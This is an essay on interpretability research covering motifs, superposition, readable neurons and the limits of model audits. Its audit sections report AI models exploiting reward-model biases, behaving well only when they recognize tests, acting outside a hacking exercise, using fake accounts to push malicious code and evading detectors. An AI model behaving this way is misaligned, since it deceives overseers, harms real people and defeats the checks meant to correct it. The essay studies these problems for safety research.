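Researchers have begun to search for patterns automatically, as Milo and colleagues did in cells. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) proposes that these searches should specify in advance what counts as a connection, what behaviour the pattern should predict and what result would count against it. Its null model for transformers would preserve the number of connections and the order of the layers. Some searches, such as *GraDE* (2026), have a more limited goal. *GraDE* finds frequent patterns in neural architectures more efficiently than sampling does. But engineers designed those architectures, and a frequent pattern may still be no more common than expected by chance.

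Lindsey and colleagues had already noticed feed-forward loops in their attribution graphs, including the one that leads from Dallas to Austin. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* counts patterns in 99 such graphs and reports more feed-forward loops than expected in every graph, with an average z-score of 25.7. The forum LessWrong rejected this post under its rule against work reliant on language models.

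That number is not reliable. The post describes a null model in which every connection runs from an earlier layer to a later one, which rules out cycles and two-way connections. Yet it also reports that both were much rarer in the real graphs than in the randomized ones, so the randomized graphs must have contained some. Comparing the real graphs with ones that contain these impossible connections would make feed-forward loops look unusually common.

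Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, has a much firmer null model, for pairs of heads. If W is the matrix with which one head writes to the residual stream and R is the matrix with which a later head reads from it, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the two heads' directions had nothing to do with each other, the average of C² would be exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. Untrained models match this value. In trained ones, 70% to 89% of pairs differ from it by more than two standard deviations, some because they are strongly coupled and others because they avoid each other.

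A null model that nearly every pair of heads violates cannot identify the interesting ones, so Wang compared each pair in GPT-2 Small with other pairs of the same type and the same distance between layers. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections, which divided the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, although the search used only the model's weights, not its behaviour. Freezing the outputs of the whole community removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random tokens, compared with 60.8% for freezing the five induction heads alone and 1.9% for a typical random set of heads from the same layers.

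Wang repeated the ablation in six models, so this kind of community recurs. But Wang chose this community for ablation because researchers already knew what induction heads do. The search did not reveal a new function, and the functions of the other four communities have not yet been identified.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) instead looks for neurons that are important for the same prompts more often than expected by chance. It then tests on new prompts whether the model depends on them. As a check, its measure of importance recovered 61% to 93% of the arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found. This is a good way to find patterns that recur across prompts, but a theory would also have to cover other models.

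### Which parts of a theory exist

The table compares the patterns found in neural networks by the three things that the theory of the feed-forward loop provides.

| Pattern | Null model | Function | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariance and unions | None | Recognize things at several angles | When the data contain several angles (untested) |
| Successor heads | Hardly needed | Give the next item in a list | Not established |
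| Copy suppression | None | Restrain excessive copying | Not established |
| Reused mover heads | Overlap with less similar tasks | Choose among options in the text | In tasks that require such a choice |
| Communities of heads | Yes, for pairs | Known for one community | Not established |

The last column is the weakest. Induction heads are the main exception, since researchers know roughly what architecture and how much repetition in the training text these heads need to form. Most other patterns have only a name, a function and a list of models that contain them, which makes them empirical generalizations in Merton's sense.

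Copy suppression could probably become a theory soonest, because its function suggests when it should appear and how strong it should be. If suppression exists to correct excessive copying, it should develop after copying during training and be weaker in models whose earlier layers copy less. Researchers could test this by training models on less repetitive text to weaken the early copying. If suppression stayed just as strong, they would need another explanation for it.

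## General principles drawn from circuits, and their standing

Copy suppression and the other patterns found so far each concern one kind of circuit. Researchers have also drawn broader principles from circuits that are supposed to hold whatever a network computes. Some could be laws, which hold over a stated range and could be refuted by a measurement. Others are assumptions adopted so that research can go ahead, or just tools that help people find things. A tool can stay useful despite known exceptions, but a law with unexplained exceptions needs revision.

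### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that features correspond to directions in a network's activations. In its narrow form, each feature has a single direction, and the distance along it gives the feature's strength. The hypothesis is one of the assumptions that researchers in learning mechanics hope to derive.

In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues looked for exceptions to the idea that every feature is one-dimensional. A property that takes up two dimensions isn't necessarily an exception. A city's location needs a latitude and a longitude, but each coordinate means something alone, so they can count as two features. They therefore limited their search to irreducible features, which cannot be split into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together.

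Researchers found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Each day has two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. They don't vary independently, since when one is 1 the other must be 0, and for most days neither is 0. To check that the models used the circle, the researchers changed only the day's position on it as the models processed prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and the answers changed to match. Feucht and colleagues later showed that Llama does the addition with ordinary numbers, so the circle stores the day but isn't where the addition happens.

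The narrow form is therefore false as a universal law, though it may still describe most features well. A broader form, in which a feature may fill several dimensions, is consistent with the circle. It is also consistent with almost any other result, because every shape fits into a flat space with enough dimensions, and the hypothesis sets no limit on the number. Linear representation was useful as a research tool even here, since Engels and colleagues discovered the circles by grouping sparse autoencoder features, each of which is a single direction.

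### Neurons with several jobs

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. If every neuron represented one feature, researchers would have less need to describe features as directions in activation space.

Olah and colleagues offered an explanation in "Zoom In", based on one circuit. A neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows, car bodies and wheels. Its strongest connections to the next layer led mostly to neurons that detect dogs. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had too few neurons and stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cars and dogs rarely appear together in photographs, so sharing neurons would do little harm.

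A polysemantic neuron alone is weak evidence for superposition, because polysemanticity can have other causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. In the earlier example, the directions for "cat" and "dog" are rotated, so the second neuron responds to both animals. The other two causes are features that the network represents nonlinearly and compositional representations that contain no separate features.

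### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in 2022 with a toy network that squeezes n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

x is the list of feature values, and W is a matrix whose columns are the features' directions, so WᵀW contains the overlap between every pair of directions. Because ReLU removes negative values, the constants b can cancel small overlaps. In training, each feature was zero with a probability called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers had labelled important.

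A network with two dimensions for five features represented more of them as they became sparser. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

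We can set the weights of such a pentagon by hand to see how it works. Let every direction have length 1.20, with 72 degrees between neighbours, and let every entry of b be −0.45. Each feature is either 0 or 1.

| Features present | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly, because b cancels its overlap with its neighbours. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the network outputs feature 2 instead. This kind of error is called interference. If each feature is present half the time, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs and the arrangement is useless, but if each is present 5% of the time, the figure is only 2.3%.

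The best arrangement can also change suddenly as sparsity increases. Take two equally important features and one dimension. The network can store one feature perfectly and guess a constant for the other, or it can store them in opposite directions. If each is present with probability p, the expected losses are

one feature ignored: p/3 − p²/4
opposite directions: p²/3

Sharing fails only when both features are present, so its loss contains p² and shrinks quickly as features become rarer. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, so the second feature's weight in the better of these two arrangements jumps from 0 to −1 there. Elhage and colleagues found jumps like this in trained networks and called them phase changes. In a larger version with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the network represented about two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity before it packed them more tightly.

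Whether features shared a dimension in the toy network also depended on how often they occurred together. The network tended to place features that occur together at right angles and features that rarely occur together in opposite directions. If there was too little room, it could merge features that occur together into something like their average.

The toy model shows that superposition is possible and that gradient descent produces it when it lowers the loss. It can't show how much superposition a language model contains, because Elhage and colleagues chose the features, their number and their sparsity. The compressed layer also has no ReLU, so it resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. In another experiment, the researchers trained a layer of ReLU neurons to compute absolute values, and neurons in that layer also came to represent several features each when the inputs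 were sparse.

### A scaling law from overlaps

The toy model has led to one quantitative result about large models. The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore proposed superposition as a cause. They used weight decay to control how much superposition the toy network developed and measured how its loss depended on m, the number of dimensions.

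With little superposition, the network represents roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest, so its loss depends on how often the ignored features occur. If the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/iᵃ, where a is greater than 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/mᵃ⁻¹. Other frequency distributions may not give a power law.

With strong superposition, the network represents all n features and its loss comes from their overlaps. Geometry sets a limit on how small these can be. For n directions of length 1, the average squared overlap is at least

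(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m if n is much larger than m. With 50,000 features, doubling the dimensions from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers this limit from 0.00098 to 0.00048. The loss should therefore halve when the width doubles, for many different distributions of frequencies. In several families of open language models, Liu, Liu and Gore found that the vectors for output tokens overlapped about as much as the theory predicts. The part of the loss that depends on width fell roughly as 1/m to the power 0.9, close to the predicted power of 1.

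This result is the closest to a law of anything researchers have drawn from superposition. It gives a specific exponent and the condition under which it should hold, and nobody adjusted the exponent to fit the data. But researchers had known for years that loss follows a power law, and other theories also produce power laws, so the agreement does not establish superposition as the cause. The evidence from real models is also limited to token vectors in the residual stream, so it doesn't show whether neurons are in superposition.

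### The founding example, read again

Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found the car circuit in 2019. Cammarata argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread it. He describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

If the network had hidden "car" among the dog neurons, some later neuron should read the combination and recover it. According to Cammarata, none does. He considers the connections ordinary generalization, in which a later neuron reuses parts of an earlier one. The circuit was the only example of its kind that he and Olah published. He never saw another and knows of no one else who has published one. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he also now thinks the neuron for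 cats and cars detects a V shape that both have in common.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer, whereas he and his colleagues had been able to interpret almost none of them in the original network. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

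The experiment on size is the strongest evidence against the original explanation, which attributed superposition to a shortage of neurons. It is weaker evidence against the toy model, which can also merge related features when space is limited. The improved networks do the task without messy neurons, but superposition could still have caused the messy neurons in the original network. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture and tracked its least legible neurons. He reports that they spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

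He calls this pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and develops related ones, which lead to further functions in the same way. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

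Recursive generalization could become too easy an explanation, since a determined reader can connect almost any two concepts through a chain of associations. But it also predicts an order. The neuron has to respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", and researchers can test that on copies of the network saved during training. Superposition requires no intermediate step, and it predicts sharing mostly between things that rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalization predicts sharing between related things. Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has looked, but a fair test would follow neurons chosen at random.

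### How readable the neurons of a language model are

In 2023, the median neuron in a small language model scored 0 out of 14 on one interpretability rubric. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, had very different results. Neurons in models of this type can take strongly positive or strongly negative values, and he counts the two sides, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and 7% have two related functions, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

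These percentages depend on what counts as one job and which activations are too weak to include. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* activates strongly on text about the ship, but also weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", a connection that an automatic labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

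*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion study from Goodfire that Cammarata co-wrote, tested neurons more formally. It used a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not check the 90% estimate directly. This model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. Within the chosen blocks, the researchers switched off the 92.2% of neurons that activated most weakly for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were truly polysemantic.

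AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers measured the quality of the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used a description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron, and it was right 95% of the time. The passages for comparison were random text, so this was a fairly easy test.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers switched off the real neuron and inserted the predictions, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could repair. This result applies only to strong activations.
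- From the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is the hardest to pass by accident, because a vague or mistaken description would give little help in beating the strongest of billions of examples.

Other teams have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and used neurons to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about who wrote the Gospels. It adds the name "John" in both cases,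 for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The "John" neuron has one function judged by its output and two judged by its input. The better description depends on the researcher's goal. A researcher studying how the model produces a name can treat the neuron as a single unit, but one who switches it off to remove the model's knowledge of hacking tools might also damage its knowledge of the Bible.

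### Interference in the residual stream

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) presents direct evidence of superposition in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream.

Virtual weights give the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. In one model, for example, the virtual weights from each input token to each possible next token number 16.8 million. They all derive from about 2.1 million trained parameters, so training cannot set each one separately, and some should come out wrong as a side effect of getting others right.

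One example is the model's completion of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the correct token after "IN" is "E". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" instead promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight, which Turner and colleagues call an interference weight, can only make predictions worse. It persists because other paths nearly always outweigh it, and its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential weights from the same token.

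Both ends of the connection in this example are ordinary tokens, so the example does not depend on a sparse autoencoder or on anyone's opinion of what a neuron means. It is therefore stronger evidence for superposition than the car circuit, although it comes from a very small model.

Researchers had hoped that removing interference would leave a sparse network that they could read like a program. To test this, Turner and colleagues rewrote the neurons as 4,096 features and expanded the whole model into 331 million virtual weights. Deleting the 70% of these weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss for language models), and deleting 85% raised it by about 0.07. But tens of millions of helpful weights remained, more than the original model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units for a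 sparse description, and that ranking the weights better would not help much.

The study is compatible with Cammarata's main claim, because interference between virtual weights arises in the residual stream and his evidence concerns neurons. Linsefors (2026) combines the two positions in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, where it is needed much more, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, the toy model, the scaling law and the "utions" example all describe the residual stream, and the dispute is about whether their conclusions also apply to neurons.

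How well superposition is supported depends on the claim. In a narrow channel that must carry many sparse features, it follows from geometry and training, and researchers have measured its effects. As an explanation of why neurons seem to serve several functions, it was only a working assumption, and the evidence of 2026 counts against it in most cases. Gorton's results with a sparse autoencoder on InceptionV1 still show that single neurons don't capture everything, since some features responded to curves at angles that no neuron covered. Even this is not the arbitrary mixing that researchers had feared, because a curve at an angle between those of two detectors is related to both.

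### Whether readable neurons explain behaviour

Several researchers doubt that cleaner neurons change much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata himself agrees that the essay does not offer a full solution and that the importance of combinations of neurons is still an open question.

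The modular addition network gives the critics some support. Simple formulas describe most of its neurons, but a list of all 433 formulas would not have revealed that the network adds by rotation. To discover that, Nanda and colleagues had to work out how the neurons combine. Feucht and colleagues did explain a behaviour in Llama with 28 readable neurons, but it was a simple one, adding two numbers. Listing what neurons do has not yet explained anything as complicated as a model's decision to deceive its user.

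The number of neurons involved also grows. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats Tigges and colleagues' sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. The table shows the smallest and largest models of Google's Gemma 3 family.

| Model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
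|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 37.9% | 14,000 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | 286,000 |

Larger models are proportionally sparser, but a researcher tracing one prediction through the largest one has twenty times as many neurons to consider. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary models, though by only 40% in one of them. The Goodfire result also looks less sparse after counting the block of neurons that every token uses, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Under their rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

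These numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a neuron can be readable and still be one of 286,000 that matter. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate. The growing count is the more serious problem for a general theory, because even with a correct label for every neuron in a large model, researchers would still need principles that describe how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together.

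### Why the re-examination took seven years

Superposition shaped how the field worked from the early 2020s. If neurons mix features arbitrarily, studying them one by one is a waste of time. Researchers therefore built sparse autoencoders, scaled them to millions of features, and spent years investigating the splitting and instability of those features. Some of this work may have addressed defects in the autoencoders rather than properties of the networks.

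Besides the car circuit, two other results made neurons seem hopeless to interpret. Neurons scored low in 2023, and the toy model gave a clear account of why they would. But the scores were low partly because the labelling tools were poor, and the toy model assumed that sparse features exist, which was unproven for real networks. Neither result tested whether any later neuron in InceptionV1 recovered "car" from the dog neurons. Researchers could have checked this in 2020, since they had all the weights.

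The hypothesis also discouraged researchers from re-examining neurons, which might have corrected it. Anyone who believed that neurons were arbitrary mixtures had little reason to look again, and a researcher who did could count a confusing neuron as one more case of superposition. A few groups kept studying neurons anyway. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, found neurons with clear meanings that recurred across separately trained copies of GPT-2.

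Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to develop both the theory and the autoencoders, has changed direction. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now gives priority to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

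Recursive generalization now has about as much evidence behind it as superposition had in 2020. It rests on a few memorable examples and one researcher's long experience of looking at neurons. Nobody has published a count of how often a randomly chosen neuron grows in the predicted order.

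## Whether auditing each model can replace a general theory in AI safety

Someone deciding whether to release a model may not need to know how neurons develop in general, because the decision concerns one set of weights that researchers can examine directly. In a model audit, researchers check one trained model for dangerous or unwanted properties, such as a tendency to deceive its users. If audits were reliable enough, AI safety could perhaps do without a general theory of circuits.

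People who think auditing each model can replace a general theory often compare it to medicine, since a physician can diagnose pneumonia without a general theory of life. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a "brain scan" of AI models that would have a high probability of revealing lying, power-seeking and many other problems. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again, as a doctor might before and after prescribing a drug. He expected interpretability to reach this point within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

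The comparison with medicine supports auditing less than it seems to. A physician can read a chest scan because healthy lungs look much the same in everyone and studies of many patients have shown how often such scans miss a disease. This is general knowledge about human bodies, though it falls far short of a theory of life. Auditors have much less general knowledge about AI models.

### What audits have found

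In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditing on a model they had deliberately given a flaw. They trained it to aim for high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that its training had never rewarded.

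Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their techniques included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke strange behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts. Amodei reports that some teams used interpretability tools productively, but it is hard to say how much the tools helped, because an ordinary search of the training data could find the invented documents.

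Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence that looking inside a model can change a conclusion about it. The model never misbehaved in tests that gave it opportunities to do so. But it often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Anthropic's researchers found the directions in its activations that represented this recognition, then weakened those directions. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The suppression was only partial, so the experiment does not show how the model would behave if it were sure a situation was real.

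That audit did not need a full account of the model, but it relied on the general principle that features correspond to directions. Henry (2026) points out in *Whatever the Odds* that researchers will need other tools if this principle stops holding in much more capable models.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool consists of two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a list of activations in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain much of the information in the activations. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its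 output did not mention this. AI agents with the tool also investigated deliberately misaligned models better than agents without it, and could succeed without the training data.

The descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction instead of accurate description. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, objects that the tool may describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases with independent methods, which reasonably answers the objection for those cases, but many other descriptions go unchecked.

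Other audits in 2026 began after a model had caused real harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

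### What a clean result is worth

Each of these audits found something, but an audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Henry quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that an audit never raises a false alarm but detects a real hidden objective with probability d. After a clean result, the chance that the model has one anyway is

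0.1(1 − d) / (1 − 0.1d)

In the exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four attempts succeeded, which suggests a detection rate of 75%. But with so few attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%.

| Detection rate of the audit | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 19% | 8.3% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Depending on the detection rate, a clean result could therefore be almost no evidence that a model is free of problems, or almost conclusive evidence. Researchers cannot measure that rate on the audited model, because they do not know what problems it has, if any. They have to estimate it from other models whose problems they already know, and assume that the new model is similar. The four teams' audits were not four comparable attempts, because the teams had different access and all studied the same model with the same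 planted objective.

A search that Anthropic ran in July 2026 illustrates the problem, although it covered transcripts instead of activations. The company was looking for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but they missed a fourth because the search had left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered the omission only while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

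The second search deserves more trust than the first, partly because it found all four known cases, which is a small test of its detection rate. But the company knew about these cases when it designed the search, and a new kind of incident might leave different signs.

The completeness problem is worse inside a model, where nobody has a list of places to look. A commenter on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that to answer a question about a model perfectly, an auditor would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter adds that suppressive attention heads and models' ability to compensate for ablated parts make even an imperfect answer hard to trust in practice.

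### Findings that lapse

Even a finding that is correct for one set of inputs may not hold for another. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give several examples in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one set of sentences, but to a different pattern in another set. Researchers also spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance.

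A successor model raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up work on the UK incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be more aware that they are being evaluated. Only the first explanation would give some reason to expect good behaviour in real use. To tell which is correct, researchers would need to know how training affects both behaviour and awareness of evaluation, because more runs of the same test could not distinguish the two explanations.

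Developers can also invalidate a finding by acting on it. If they train a model until a detector no longer responds, they may remove what the detector was built to find, or they may only teach the model to represent it in a way the detector misses. Another commenter on Gao's essay considers this the main limit on the usefulness of pragmatic interpretability. Monitoring the detector without training against it slows this problem, but developers who use its readings to choose between versions of a model still select, to some degree, for versions that evade it.

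An audit also comes too late for some decisions. A company chooses the data, the rewards and the size of a model before it starts a large training run, when there are no weights to examine. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the 2026 incidents partly to two habits of its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that lasting progress also requires understanding how misalignment arises. Anthropic can know that Mythos 5 has these habits without knowing which change to its training would prevent them in the next model.

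### How modest a generalization would be enough

Each objection asks for knowledge that reaches beyond the audited model, but none asks for a law that covers every neural network.

| Weakness of an audit | Generalization that would help |
|---|---|
| It may have missed something | How often this method finds a given kind of problem in models of this type |
| Its findings may lapse | Which changes to a model or its surroundings leave a finding intact |
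| It cannot examine a model that does not exist yet | Which training conditions tend to produce which problems |

These are about as broad as Merton's middle-range theories. The first is a measurement and hardly requires a theory, as long as the test problems resemble the real ones. This is hard to check, because a planted objective may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. The second is probably easiest for models fine-tuned from the same original. The third most resembles the derivations that researchers have attempted for modular addition and induction heads, but of the three it is the furthest from being available for misalignment.

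A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay raises a possibility that would limit all three. Researchers might be able to divide the possible inputs into small regions and explain the model's behaviour in each, without any explanation holding across all of them. An auditor could then be right about every region examined and still have no grounds for predicting what the model does in the next one. Tests may rarely reach the regions that matter most for safety.

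### Whether AI agents can simply repeat the work

A defender of auditing can reply that general knowledge is valuable mainly because examining each case takes so much work. If AI agents can audit every new model overnight, they can replace outdated findings the next day. This reply has become more plausible since 2025, as agents have investigated misaligned models from start to finish, reviewed millions of transcripts and written usable descriptions of individual neurons.

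If audits are easy to repeat, repeating them largely solves the problem of successor models that already exist. It does much less to make an audit complete, because repeating a search helps only if each attempt misses different things. Suppose a single search finds half of all problems. If each search misses problems at random, ten searches leave about one problem in a thousand. If the method cannot detect half of all problems, that half remains however many times the search is repeated. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents missed a set of transcripts, and repeating it would have helped only if a later attempt had happened to include them.

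The auditing agents are also language models, often made by the same company with similar training. An agent may share the blind spots of the model it examines, or have unwanted goals of its own. Someone then has to establish that the agent is trustworthy, and if a third model is used to audit it, the same is true of that model.

Agents could contribute more by measuring detection rates. Researchers could plant hundreds of different problems in many models, have agents audit the models blind, and count how often each method succeeds. If a method succeeded in 75 of 100 comparable attempts instead of 3 of 4, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would narrow from 19–99% to roughly 65–83%. Automation would then produce one of the generalizations that auditing lacks, but auditing would still need such generalizations.

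### The ambitious and pragmatic camps

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems, and welcomes methods that do not examine mechanisms. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave the Sonnet 4.5 analysis as the first case study that had influenced him. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

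Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defends that vision. He compares studying a model from outside to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which immediately shows which assumptions were wrong. He also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to keep it working on future models, or at least to notice before it fails.

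Gao also thinks progress is measurable. The best-known circuit for choosing between two names in GPT-2 Small contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the neurons. His team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It used a somewhat stricter test, replacing each part outside the circuit with its average value over all kinds of training text. But the team obtained these circuits by training new models to have few connections, so the method cannot yet be used to audit deployed models. Gao concedes that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest available measures.

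The pragmatists have the better evidence about what current tools can do, since no team has fully explained even a small language model. Gao's argument about future models is harder to dismiss, because a proxy task only shows whether a method works on today's models. A team that stops there has no particular reason to expect the method to keep working if training methods change. One commenter on the DeepMind post says that Newton and Darwin could not have known in advance what their theories would be useful for. This is true of some great theories, but the same argument would justify almost any research programme, including unsuccessful ones.

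Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the mechanistic approach itself. They argue that large models are complex systems like the weather, which forecasters don't predict by tracking single molecules. An explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to compress terabytes of weights into perhaps a paragraph, losing the unusual cases where accidents tend to happen. They also cite DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

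Unusual cases are a serious problem for audits, but the argument about size is less convincing. An auditor who asks whether a model recognizes a test needs only a short answer, and can get it without summarizing the rest of the network. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want, in effect, a general theory of models, but one that circuits are too small to supply. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and looking for rules that hold at that level.

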